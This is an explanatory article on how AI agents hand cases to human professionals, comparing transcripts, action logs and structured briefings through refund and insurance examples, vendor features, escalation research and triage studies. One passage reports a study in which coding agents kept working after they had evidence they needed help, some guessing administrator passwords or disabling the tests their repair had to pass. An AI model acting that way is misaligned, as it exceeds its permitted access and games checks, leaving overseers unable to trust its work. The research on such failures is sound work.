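# Handing a case from an AI agent to a human professional: structured briefings compared with chat transcripts

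## What happens when an AI agent hands a case to a professional?

An AI agent is a system that converses with a user, looks things up and takes actions over many steps. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned how to produce text from large amounts of text. Some cases go beyond what the agent can do or what its operator allows it to do, so a person has to deal with them, such as a doctor, a lawyer, a financial adviser, or a manager with the power to grant an exception. A handoff is the transfer of the case to that person, including its information and the responsibility for it. Escalation means deciding that a case must go to a person and routing it there.

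The professional who takes over the case was not part of the AI agent's conversation. They may receive a transcript, a short briefing, or both.

### A refund request, from first message to decision

An ordinary refund request illustrates the steps. The figures below come from a sample note in *AI-Human Collaboration in Support*, a guide for companies that use Intercom's customer service agent, Fin. The conversation is hypothetical.

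A business customer uses the chat on a software company's website to ask for a refund on a $299 invoice. He says he tried to cancel before the renewal date, but the cancellation page would not load. The agent asks for the invoice number, then looks up the account and the refund policy. The charge is 34 days old, and the policy allows refunds within 30 days. The agent would decline this request from most customers, but this one is on the Enterprise plan, and under the company's instructions only a person may refuse a refund to Enterprise customers. The agent tells him that the account team will reply within two hours. It then writes the team a note with the request, the invoice, the policy, the customer's plan and a recommendation to consult the account manager before declining.

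The account manager reads the note an hour later. From the note alone, the case looks like a late request from a valuable customer. She opens the conversation, notices the remark about the cancellation page, checks the website's error records for that day and approves the refund.

The account manager is the reviewer, the professional who receives the case and answers for the decision. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that accountability requires an understanding that fits the responsibility, access to the relevant evidence, and the authority to decide. She had all three. A colleague who could see only the note, and could only press a button under it, would carry the same responsibility with much less evidence and authority.

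### Three records of one case

The refund request produces three records. The transcript records word for word what the user and the agent said to each other. The action log lists the agent's searches, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a billing database) and the changes it made. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, writes this log as each step happens. The structured briefing is a short case summary with fixed fields, written to support the reviewer's decision.

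| Item in the refund case | Transcript | Action log | Structured briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | In the customer's own words | Absent | One sentence |
| The failed attempt to cancel | One remark, early on | Absent, because the agent never looked into it | Absent |
| Amount and age of the charge | Only what the two sides happened to mention | Full billing entry, with the time of the lookup | $299, 34 days |
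| The refund rule | Absent, unless the agent explained it | The search and the policy text it returned | 30-day limit |
| The customer's plan | Absent | In the account lookup | Enterprise |
| What to do next | A promised reply within two hours | Absent | Consult the account manager before declining |

The action log contains no search for a cancellation attempt, so a reader who knows about the customer's remark can tell that nobody has checked it. Nothing in the briefing indicates this. The briefing is also the only one of the three records in which the agent had to choose what to include.

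A summary written by an AI may be a loose paragraph about the chat rather than a structured briefing. In its guide, Intercom recommends five fields for the note: what the customer asked for, what the agent collected, what it found, why it escalated and what the person should do next. Intercom advises companies to write this format into the agent's instructions rather than leave the contents to the agent's general reasoning. A book chapter published by Manning instead puts data into fields and uses one or two sentences of free text for what the fields cannot cover. For example, the text might say that a user looked up an insurance claim, saw that it was paid and asked for a representative to get more details.

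Even the transcript may be incomplete. If a platform does not supply one, the builder has to assemble it message by message, and the chapter from Manning treats timestamps and button clicks as optional. Summaries can also omit clicks. Ada's *Transcript summaries*, the documentation of another customer service agent, describes a summary that appears after the last message of the transcript and covers typed messages but not button clicks, so it would leave out a customer's choice of "cancel my plan" from a menu.

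### Taking over, or authorising

After a takeover, the reviewer does the remaining work. In the refund case, the account manager took over, checked the error records and made the decision herself. A reviewer in her position needs to know what the agent has already done, what it tried and failed to find out, and what it has promised. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Smart* gives an example closer to the professions. A customer asks about the tax consequences of withdrawing money from a retirement account. The answer depends on regulation and on the customer's circumstances, so the agent passes the conversation to a financial adviser, who has to work out the answer.

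In an authorisation review, the agent prepares the last step and the reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. If the software company had used this arrangement, the agent would have drafted a $299 refund for the account manager to approve. To decide, she would need the exact action, the reasons for it, the rule it would make an exception to and some idea of whether it could be undone. The conversation history is useful only where it bears on those points.

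According to a Salesforce developer tutorial, a confirmation step prevents an agent from acting without approval, but not from doing the wrong thing, such as escalating a case it had already escalated in the same conversation. The tutorial's remedy is a variable that tracks the earlier escalation. A human approver would need that information too, because the second request to approve an escalation looks the same as the first.

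Timing matters as much as the division of work. In a live transfer, the user is still there. Cisco's *Enhance your efficiency using AI-generated summaries*, written for staff who take phone calls in its Webex contact centre software, describes a notification that opens a summary of the context and the reasons for the call and the transfer. The staff member has seconds to read it but can ask the caller about anything missing. If several AI agents handled the call, the staff member gets a summary from each. A human can also start a live transfer. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes a Salesforce feature that lets a supervisor follow conversations as they happen and move one to a representative, which removes the AI agent from it.

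When the review comes later, the user has usually gone, so the reviewer has to send a message and wait for each missing fact. The reviewer needs a record that lasts until the review. Cisco's summary of a transferred call disappears from the staff member's screen when the call ends, which suits a live conversation but would be useless for a decision the next morning. The reviewer also needs to know the deadline and the time of each lookup, because an account balance or a test result may have changed since.

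In some systems, only part of the case waits for the professional. Ekho's sales agent can ask the sales staff a question, such as whether a part fits a particular vehicle, while it continues talking to the buyer and sending follow-up messages. It can have up to three questions open at once in each conversation. The salesperson is responsible only for the reply to each question, and the agent remains responsible for the rest of the conversation, which may have moved on before the reply arrives.

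### What current products pass on

Product documentation is a good guide to what a handoff contains and no guide to how well it works. Most of it also concerns customer service, where the person who picks up the case is more often a support representative than a doctor or lawyer. (The manuals tend to call that person an "agent" or "live agent", which can confuse a reader who expects the word to mean software.)

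When an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio hands over a case, it passes on the full conversation and a set of variables. Microsoft's listed defaults include the last topic the customer raised, the phrases that triggered each topic, the language and a conversation identifier. The agent also passes on variables the builder has defined, such as a store location. Some of this information helps route the case to the right person, and some informs that person. The list doesn't include a written summary of the case, but the builder can supply one in an optional private message.

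The variables are also incomplete. The list of topics leaves out any that the agent reached by redirection, and where several topics have variables with similar names, the most recently defined one takes precedence. A customer who gives one order number and later another could therefore appear, outside the transcript, to have given only the second. Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* describes the process for companies whose staff work in another vendor's software. The transcript is sent as an attachment and the variables as a separate object, and the company has to write an adapter that unpacks both, so what the reviewer sees depends partly on that adapter. Microsoft's own contact centre software also offers an AI-written summary, in paragraph or structured form, when one human representative consults another or transfers a conversation.

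Intercom's AI agent, Fin, by default summarises the conversation and puts the summary in an internal note in a new conversation for the human team, according to *Escalate to a human*, Intercom's documentation on how other software can trigger a handoff. The software that requests the handoff can add up to 10,000 characters of background, which staff see above the summary and the customer never sees. This applies to companies that use Intercom's own helpdesk. If a company runs Fin inside another platform, the added background does not appear and that platform has to pass the user to a person itself.

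Companies can also have Fin post a summary as a step in an automated workflow. According to Intercom's *Get AI conversation summaries*, this step is available on only one subscription plan and only for conversations of more than three messages. Shorter conversations arrive without this summary, which does little harm if the reviewer can read the messages. The five-field note is another option, but only where the company has written it into its procedures. Staff may also not read the handoff note, however good it is, which Intercom lists among the common failures.

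Salesforce's Agentforce can hand over both a summary and a link to the conversation, but what staff receive depends heavily on configuration. The *Agentforce Implementation Guide* describes two standard actions for opening a case. The first, for customers whose identity the system has verified, fills the case with the information gathered from the customer, a summary of the agent's progress, a link to the conversation and any attachments. The second uses the information gathered and, as the guide describes it, adds neither summary nor link. In its worked example, about a fictional maker of diabetes devices, the guide replaces the first action with the second to make the agent easier to build and test, and suggests restoring the first later. If a company forgot to restore it, its staff would receive less information than the product can provide.

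Phone handoffs involve even less preparation by default. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* explains that when a caller asks for a human, the standard setup transfers the call immediately, before the AI agent can collect data or run tools. A builder can change this, for instance by requiring an email address or an open case before the transfer.

Salesforce's Conversation Catch-Up feature, which an administrator has to switch on, shows a one-line summary and a longer description to the person who accepts a transferred conversation. Doroftei reports in *Increase Your Service Reps' Efficiency With Work Summaries in Salesforce* that the feature also works when an Agentforce agent transfers the conversation, and that the system does not save the text after the representative dismisses it. Salesforce also produces separate summaries at the end of a messaging session, which are saved. In the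 setup taught in Salesforce's *Set Up Einstein Work Summaries*, they go into the case's Summary, Issue and Resolution fields.

TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* lists what should move with a case: the transcript, the account history, the actions already taken, the reason for escalation, suggested next steps and any risk or policy flags. The actions already taken seem least likely to be passed on. None of the three vendors lists the action log among the items a handoff includes by default. Salesforce keeps detailed event logs, but presents them as a way for administrators to monitor the agent and fix its faults. Reviewers mostly learn what the agent did from the agent's own summary.

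### Where the fixed formats came from

Fixed fields for case notes are much older than AI agents. Before the late 1960s, American medical records had no common format, according to VisualDx's *The Medical School Brown Bag Lunch that Changed My Life*, a friend's recollection of the physician Lawrence Weed. Weed wanted doctors to organise the record around the patient's problems. He published an early article in 1964, and *Medical records that guide and teach* (Weed, 1968) brought the idea to readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The idea spread quickly. A doctor writing on KevinMD (2017) remembers chief residents teaching it as a new concept in 1973, and most medical schools taught it by 1977, according to *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* (Froom, 1977).

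The SOAP note is the part of Weed's system that became universal. Doctors write one for each problem. "Subjective" holds what the patient reports, and "objective" holds what the doctor finds by examination, laboratory tests and imaging. "Assessment" is the doctor's judgement of what the findings mean, and "plan" is what the doctor intends to do. The first two headings separate a person's own account from what somebody has verified. In the refund case, the failed cancellation page would clearly have belonged under "subjective". In the five-field note, it could only go in the one-sentence request, alongside the request itself.

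SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) began as a format for spoken messages in the US Navy. The health care organisation Kaiser Permanente adapted it for hospitals in the early 2000s, for situations such as a nurse phoning a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. The caller says what is happening now, gives only the relevant history, offers a view of what is wrong and then asks for something specific. SBAR is a closer precedent for a reviewer's briefing than a SOAP note is, because it ends with what the listener should do rather than what the writer plans to do. For the account manager, the message might have been: "An Enterprise customer wants a $299 refund and expects a reply within two hours. The charge is 34 days old and the limit is 30. The request is outside policy, but he reports a failed attempt to cancel that nobody has checked. Please check the error records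 before refusing."

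## When should an agent hand over, and to whom?

The refund request reached the account manager because the software company has a fixed rule that only a person may refuse a refund to an Enterprise customer. Fixed rules are the simplest trigger for an escalation. The software escalates a case based on a fact such as the customer's plan, the sum of money or the type of decision, however confident the agent is. Some operators set very broad rules, such as making a medical agent defer all advice about an individual patient. A fixed rule fails when the fact is wrong. If the billing system had listed the customer under an old, cheaper plan, the agent would have refused the refund on its own. Fixed rules also fail in situations that whoever wrote them did not foresee, and they send easy cases to a person along with the hard ones.

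A user can also ask for a person. Software that looks for words such as "human" or "representative" in a single message will miss a customer who writes "this is getting nowhere" and react to one who asks whether a human packed the parcel. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that treats such signals only as proposals for a handoff. The system keeps counters across turns, and a fixed policy decides whether to hand over based on the state of the conversation. This should reduce false alarms, but if the policy is too strict, a customer who has clearly asked for a person will go on talking to software.

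At the bank NatWest, a separate language model checks a fraud-reporting agent's chats for customers who want to stop or who seem vulnerable, and directs them elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the handoffs made were necessary (precision) and that the system made over 90% of the necessary handoffs (recall). The bank measured both with prepared trigger phrases, and real customers may use different words.

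With a confidence trigger, the system estimates the chance that its answer is right and escalates when the estimate falls below a set level. The trigger is only as reliable as this estimate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models prediction tasks with known outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on spotting toxic comments. An operator who trusted the average would escalate loan decisions that the model could have made and let through wrong decisions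 about comments.

Conflicting evidence is a better trigger for handover where the facts matter more than the model's confidence in its own answer. The system checks whether two items relevant to the decision disagree. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted such conflicts in programming and database tasks, along with missing and ambiguous information. One task asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. An agent may pick one version and carry on, or it may never see both. In the refund case, the agent did not open the website's error records, so it had nothing to compare with the billing entry. Checking only at the start doesn't help much. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task text but not the database, the share of planted gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

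Lack of progress shows up in the action log. In the prototype described in *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025), a monitoring program hands over when an agent repeats the same call too often, for example more than three times, or when a step takes unusually long. The evidence that this helps is thin. The monitored agent succeeded in 84% of 517 runs, compared with 76% of 512 runs without the monitor, but there were only three handoffs, so they cannot explain the improvement. Counting repeats can also trigger an unnecessary handoff, since a temporary fault may clear on the next attempt, and it can miss a stuck agent that keeps trying slightly different commands.

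*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents, offers a more exact measure. For each kind of fault, it lists the observations that together show the agent needs outside help. If an agent lacks permission to write to a folder, for example, it must have had an edit refused and either checked who owns the folder or tried and failed to change its permissions. An operator can write such a list only for faults it already knows about.

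The software has to check each message as it arrives for danger signs, such as symptoms of a medical emergency or talk of suicide, because these cannot wait until the conversation ends. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health chatbot showed its crisis messages inconsistently. They appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms, the chatbot's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

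### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose an agent has prepared a decision. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong and L the loss if a wrong decision goes through. Without review, the expected loss is p × L.

A review costs c, which covers the professional's time and any harm from the delay. It also misses some errors. Let q be the chance, over all the cases reviewed, that an error survives the review. The expected cost with a review is then q × L + c, and the review pays when

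(p − q) × L > c.

If an agent is wrong in 4% of cases and each error costs $5,000, the expected cost is $200 per case. A $60 review that reduces the error rate to 1% lowers the expected cost to $110 ($50 for the remaining errors and $60 for the review), saving $90 per case.

Now suppose the same reviewer receives a poor handoff and errors survive in 3% of cases. The expected cost with a review is $150 + $60 = $210, which is $10 more than with no review. The agent and the reviewer are as capable as before, but the reviewer now catches one error in four instead of three in four. With these figures, the review costs more than it saves once q rises above 2.8%. A poor handoff can also raise c. Even if the reviewer still catches three errors in four, the review loses money once reconstructing the case pushes c above $150.

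The rule helps an operator set a confidence threshold or decide how many cases to review, but it does not determine who has the right to decide. If the law or the operator reserves a decision for a person, the case goes to that person regardless of the calculation. In a takeover, q is the chance that the reviewer's own answer is wrong. If q is high in a reserved case, the sensible response is to improve the handoff.

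The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the classic analysis in 1957 and 1970. His reject option lets the machine decline to name a character. The best policy is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is compared with declining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold of the same form for language models. A model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. With a $60 review and a $5,000 loss, the threshold is 98.8%.

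This version assumes that the person who receives the case is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption in an analysis of handoffs from a junior AI agent to a senior one. The threshold falls as the senior agent's error rate, q, rises. In the example above, it is 97.8% when q is 1% and 95.8% when q is 3%, so an agent that is right 96% of the time should escalate when q is 1% and act alone when q is 3%. The analysis also includes the work that the junior agent would still have to do. More of that work remains early in a task, so escalation is more attractive then than at the end.

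Learning to defer makes the decision to hand over depend on the particular expert. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) train a system on an expert's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can learn where the expert does better. Suppose an agent is 90% sure about each of two loan applications, one from a salaried borrower and one from a new business. The loan officer is nearly always right about salaried borrowers but no better than the agent about new businesses. Chow's rule treats the applications alike because the agent is equally sure of both, whereas a system that has learned to defer would hand over only the salaried borrower's. However, if the experts in the training data had the full file, the system will overestimate how well they decide from a three-line handoff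 note.

The timing of a handoff can affect q too. In a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, an AI agent answered standard customer enquiries while human workers supervised it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared 11,069 of these chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

When monitoring software handed over a chat because the question was beyond the agent, the chat took 19% longer, but there was no clear difference in customer ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. When the software handed over because it had detected frustration, ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points and the chats took 41% longer. These handovers came late in the conversation, and the workers who took over wrote fewer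 messages and made less effort to find a solution. When workers stepped in earlier on their own initiative, ratings fell by only 0.52 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a case recoverable. That is plausible, but the experiment randomised which workers had the AI agent, not when handovers happened. Customers who became angry may have had harder problems to begin with.

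### Missed and needless escalations

A needless escalation wastes a review, while a missed one leaves in place an error that the reviewer might have caught. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these mistakes an agent tends to make.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recording when they escalated. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B escalated half of their cases only when the stated accuracy fell to about 53% and 56%, respectively. GPT-5-nano and three other models still escalated at least half at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted when it would escalate. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B would miss many necessary escalations, while the other four would make many needless ones.

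When the researchers stated the cost of an error and allowed more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost step by step, after which it made almost no mistakes as long as the prompt supplied the likely accuracy. The arithmetic is easy for a model to learn, but knowing the likely accuracy is harder. When the prompt left that figure out, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

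HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for information that they cannot find themselves. This is narrower than handing over a case, but it needs the same judgement. The benchmark's 300 tasks contain 1,131 planted gaps, and a simulated person answers only questions that address one of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer on the database tasks, found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions addressed one. It completed 91% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 found 23% of the gaps, with the same share of relevant questions. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 found 35% of the gaps, and 26% of its questions were relevant. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, after which it found more of the gaps and a larger share of its questions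 were relevant.

Chen and colleagues studied cases in which an agent should stop altogether. They took software repairs that an agent could normally complete and introduced faults, some of which only a person could fix. In 98.6% of the runs with such a fault, the agents collected enough evidence to show that they needed help, on average within eight steps. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued until they hit the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests that their repair had to pass. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had the evidence.

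When the researchers gave the agents a tool for escalating to a human and instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%. Agents rarely escalated needlessly, but in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, they gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70% to 64%.

One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers added a monitor that reminded it of the evidence it had collected, and the model's escalation rate rose from 16% to 43%. A script removed the fault after each accepted escalation, and the share of completed repairs rose from 8% to 22%.

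Most of the medical evidence concerns chatbots that advise patients where to seek care but do not transfer cases to a doctor. Under-triage means sending a patient to care that is not urgent enough, and over-triage means sending them to more urgent care than they need. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The study's over-triage figure appears in the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

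*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports on an assistant tested in simulated consultations. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer chatbots on respiratory questions. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* is a systematic review of earlier tools.

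| System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
| Assistant in simulated consultations | 6.9% of urgent cases | 11.0% of non-urgent and self-care cases |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory questions | 8% of high-risk answers | 5.3% of all answers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory questions | 16% of high-risk answers | 6.7% of all answers |
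| Grok 4.1, respiratory questions | 22% of high-risk answers | 7.3% of all answers |
| Earlier primary care tools | 2% to 17.2% of assessments | 8% to 29% of assessments |

The studies differ too much for the rows to be read as a ranking. The ChatGPT Health study was a stress test, with variations designed to mislead, and the lowest figure in the systematic review comes from a study with a stricter definition of under-triage. The respiratory results for high-risk questions rest on only 50 answers per chatbot. The simulated consultations are informative because the researchers set their limits in advance. The assistant stayed within the limit for over-triage but failed the 5% limit for urgent under-triage, where the true rate could have been as high as 9.8%.

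### Finding the right person

Even a well-timed escalation fails if it reaches the wrong team. NatWest's agent questions the customer and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team can take it. In tests with simulated customers based on about 3,000 past cases, it classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. Atreya and colleagues report only this relative gain, so it is unclear how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

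The recipient needs authority as well as expertise. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe an invented case in which a junior lawyer approves a standard limit on liability in a contract. The client belongs to a group with its own non-negotiable terms, and a partner notices this 90 minutes before the contract is due. The junior could read the clause, but the routing mistakenly depended on the junior recognising the client's name, which software could have checked against a list.

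CHAP is a draft open protocol for recording work that people and AI agents share. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds accepted messages to a log from which nothing can be deleted. An agent that should not decide a case can send a message that declares an abstention and gives a category, such as "insufficient_evidence", "policy_conflict" or "authority_boundary". The log therefore distinguishes a deliberate abstention from a crash or a timeout.

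The category helps with routing because each of these reasons calls for a different person. The refund case would go to the account manager under "authority_boundary". If the agent had noticed that nobody had checked the failed cancellation, the case would have gone under "insufficient_evidence" to whoever could search the website's error records. The briefing should also include the reason.

Tasks in CHAP can carry routing hints, such as how critical the task is, its deadline and its risk tier, and the agent's output can carry a confidence score. The operator decides how to use them. One sample policy requires a full review if the task is critical or the confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if the confidence is below 0.85, and otherwise at most a sample. Shahid and colleagues say that the model reports the score itself and that the operator is responsible for calibrating it. Because GPT-5-mini's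 estimates varied so much from one task to another, an operator would need to test such cut-offs separately for each type of case.

Every case also needs an owner. Alibaba assigned a worker to each chat before the AI agent began, and that worker remained responsible for finishing it. In CHAP, a handoff can go to a person or a group, and the coordinator reassigns the task when somebody accepts it. A message to a shared inbox does not by itself transfer responsibility. If a decision, such as a large goodwill payment, exceeds one person's authority, CHAP can collect votes from several reviewers.

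In another invented case, a driver reports a collision to an insurer's AI agent and mentions in passing that he was on the way to his mother's funeral. The agent flags him as a vulnerable customer, so the claim must go to a senior handler within four hours, however small it is.

People miss deadlines, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when nobody responds. CHAP attaches a default answer to short questions that come up during a task. In one example, an agent asks the human resources team whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. If nobody replies by 5 p.m., the answer defaults to "needs case by case", which, unlike "yes", commits the company to nothing.

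The operator's policy has to supply the fallback for a full review. A refund can wait, so the case could pass to the account manager's deputy before the promised two hours run out, with a message to the customer if the reply will be late. In a possible medical emergency, the agent should direct the patient to emergency care at once, whether or not a clinician has picked up the case.

CHAP has not yet been tested in comparative trials. Its log can prove that a named person approved a decision at a certain time, but Shahid and colleagues list approval without reading among the problems CHAP does not defend against.

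## What is lost when the professional gets only the transcript?

A reviewer who receives only the transcript can miss information that the agent found in a database or worked out without telling the user. Even careful reading can't recover this information, because it never entered the chat. A busy reviewer may also overlook information that careful reading would catch, such as a correction in the middle of a long conversation.

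### An insurance claim with four dates

In an invented example, a customer asks her travel insurer's AI agent to reimburse her for a $2,400 holiday that she cancelled because her father was ill. Her policy covers cancellation if a close relative falls ill after the policy begins. The conversation runs to 48 messages and about 6,000 words, partly because she pastes in emails from the tour operator.

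At turn 3 she writes that her father went into hospital on "the 2nd of May, I think". The agent replies that her policy began on 5 May and does not cover an illness that started earlier. They move on to the cost of the flights, the other travellers and the forms she will need. At turn 31 she writes, "Sorry, just found the hospital letter, it was the 12th." The agent thanks her and asks her to upload the letter. At turn 44 it promises her an answer by Friday, and it finishes by telling her that a claims handler will look at the case.

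After turn 31, the agent also opened the tour operator's booking record, but the chat doesn't mention the record or the agent's reasoning about it. According to the record, she cancelled on 10 May, two days before her father went into hospital. The agent considered whether 10 May might be the date of a partial refund but ruled this out because the record lists the refund separately. It escalated the claim because it could not explain why the cancellation came before the hospital admission.

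A hurried claims handler would probably read only the first and last few messages. Those messages date the illness to 2 May and the start of the policy to 5 May, and the agent has already explained the exclusion, so the handler would refuse the claim. A handler who read all 48 messages would see the illness date corrected to 12 May, after the policy began, and would probably pay. A handler who also had the booking record would ask the customer when her father first became ill and why she cancelled on 10 May before deciding. The claim looks sound if a doctor first saw him on 8 May and advised the family not to travel, but it may not be if he had been ill since April.

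The agent never asked that question. Someone with only the transcript has no reason to notice that it is missing, because the date that makes the question necessary is in the booking record.

### What never entered the chat

The action log would give the handler the booking record and the time of the lookup. It would not show why the agent escalated the claim, how sure the agent was that the dates conflicted, or that it had already ruled out the refund theory. The handler gets this information only if the agent or the software around it writes it down at the handoff. Otherwise the handler has to notice the conflict independently and may recheck the refund theory.

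Some designs include such a note. In the prototype by Xu, the monitoring program passes on the full chat, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. It adds a short account of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger caused the handoff. For the insurance claim, one such sentence would have prevented the wrong refusal. The agent's reason for stopping is more useful to a reviewer than its confidence, because a model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy.

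In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) studied how two records of the same work can each contain information the other lacks. Thirteen students played a game in which they carried medicines and messages between patients. After ten minutes the game stopped, and each player had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game's log recorded exact times and every movement and delivery, but it lacked the patients' requests because those were made in dialogue, which it did not record. The players knew about the requests and their own plans, but they forgot things and rarely knew exact times.

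The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor. By their estimate, reports that combined the dialogue and the log saved more than reports based on either one, although reports based on the log alone contained less false information. The benefit of combining them may be larger than in ordinary work because the researchers deliberately kept the dialogue out of the log. They also scored the reports without giving them to anyone who had to continue the game. A reviewer with only a transcript has the dialogue but not the log.

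### What the reader is likely to miss

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, the 6,000-word transcript takes 25 minutes and a 400-word briefing takes 100 seconds. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most handlers would need between 20 and 34 minutes for the transcript. If the messages are of similar length, a handler reading at the average speed reaches the correction at turn 31 after about 16 minutes. With twelve such claims a day, the handler would spend five hours reading transcripts or 20 minutes reading briefings, in addition to the time needed to check documents.

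Professionals can't be expected to read every transcript in full under those conditions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen software developers, who described their oversight of AI agents as spot checks and rules of thumb. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions.

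Scanning is faster than reading. The reading researcher Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put the speed of scanning for a particular word at about 650 words a minute. At that speed, scanning the transcript takes just over nine minutes. A computer search takes seconds, but both methods work only if the professional knows what to look for. For example, a search for "May" finds the wrong date at turn 3 and misses the correction, which reads only "it was the 12th".

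The wording of the correction also matters because people often go on relying on a statement after they have read that it was false, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 74 students with pairs of short news-style articles. The first article gave the cause of an event, such as a deliberately lit fire, and the second sometimes gave a different cause.

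When the second article repeated the original claim and withdrew it, readers later recalled 53% of the time that the account had changed. When it gave only the new cause, as the customer did with her new date, they recalled the change 32% of the time. Readers' reliance on the original cause when they answered questions about the event, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 when the correction repeated the old claim.

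The participants were students reading articles of about 100 words, so they read the correction within roughly a minute of the error. The study can't show what happens when 15 minutes of other reading separate the two, but it suggests a better way to write the correction in a briefing: "Admitted to hospital 12 May (customer first said 2 May)."

The agent may have missed the correction too. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), language models in long conversations tend to stick to their earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. If the insurance agent did this, its later messages would have kept treating the illness as older than the policy, and a handler who skipped to the end would have found the wrong conclusion confirmed.

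Reading time is only part of the problem, because even models that process every word of a record fail to work out where a case stands. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had language models continue work that another model had started. In some of the 739 tasks, the user had changed one fact while an earlier decision still applied. In others, the first model had already completed an operation, such as changing the delivery address on an order.

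GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the tasks when it had the complete history, and in 85.3% when it was given the correct current state. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the current state from the history, even though the history contained all the evidence for it.

Li and colleagues also compared three shorter records of equal length. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks when given structured notes that listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, compared with 44.7% when given the last part of the transcript and 42.8% when given a prose summary. All six models in the study completed more tasks with the structured notes than with the end of the transcript, though Kimi K2's average score was lower with the notes because it did worse on tasks with tools.

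The end of the transcript preserved little of the older evidence. In a separate set of programming tasks, it retained on average 12.6% of the relevant file locations that the first model had come across, compared with 93.0% for the structured notes. A platform that shows the reviewer only the last screen or two of a chat leaves out earlier information in a similar way. In the insurance claim, the final few messages include the promise of an answer by Friday but neither version of the hospital date.

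Promises and deadlines are easy to overlook because they often come in polite closing phrases. The customer will expect her answer on Friday even if the handler has not read the promise in turn 44. A handler who opens the case on Thursday afternoon and starts at the top will take more than 20 minutes to reach it.

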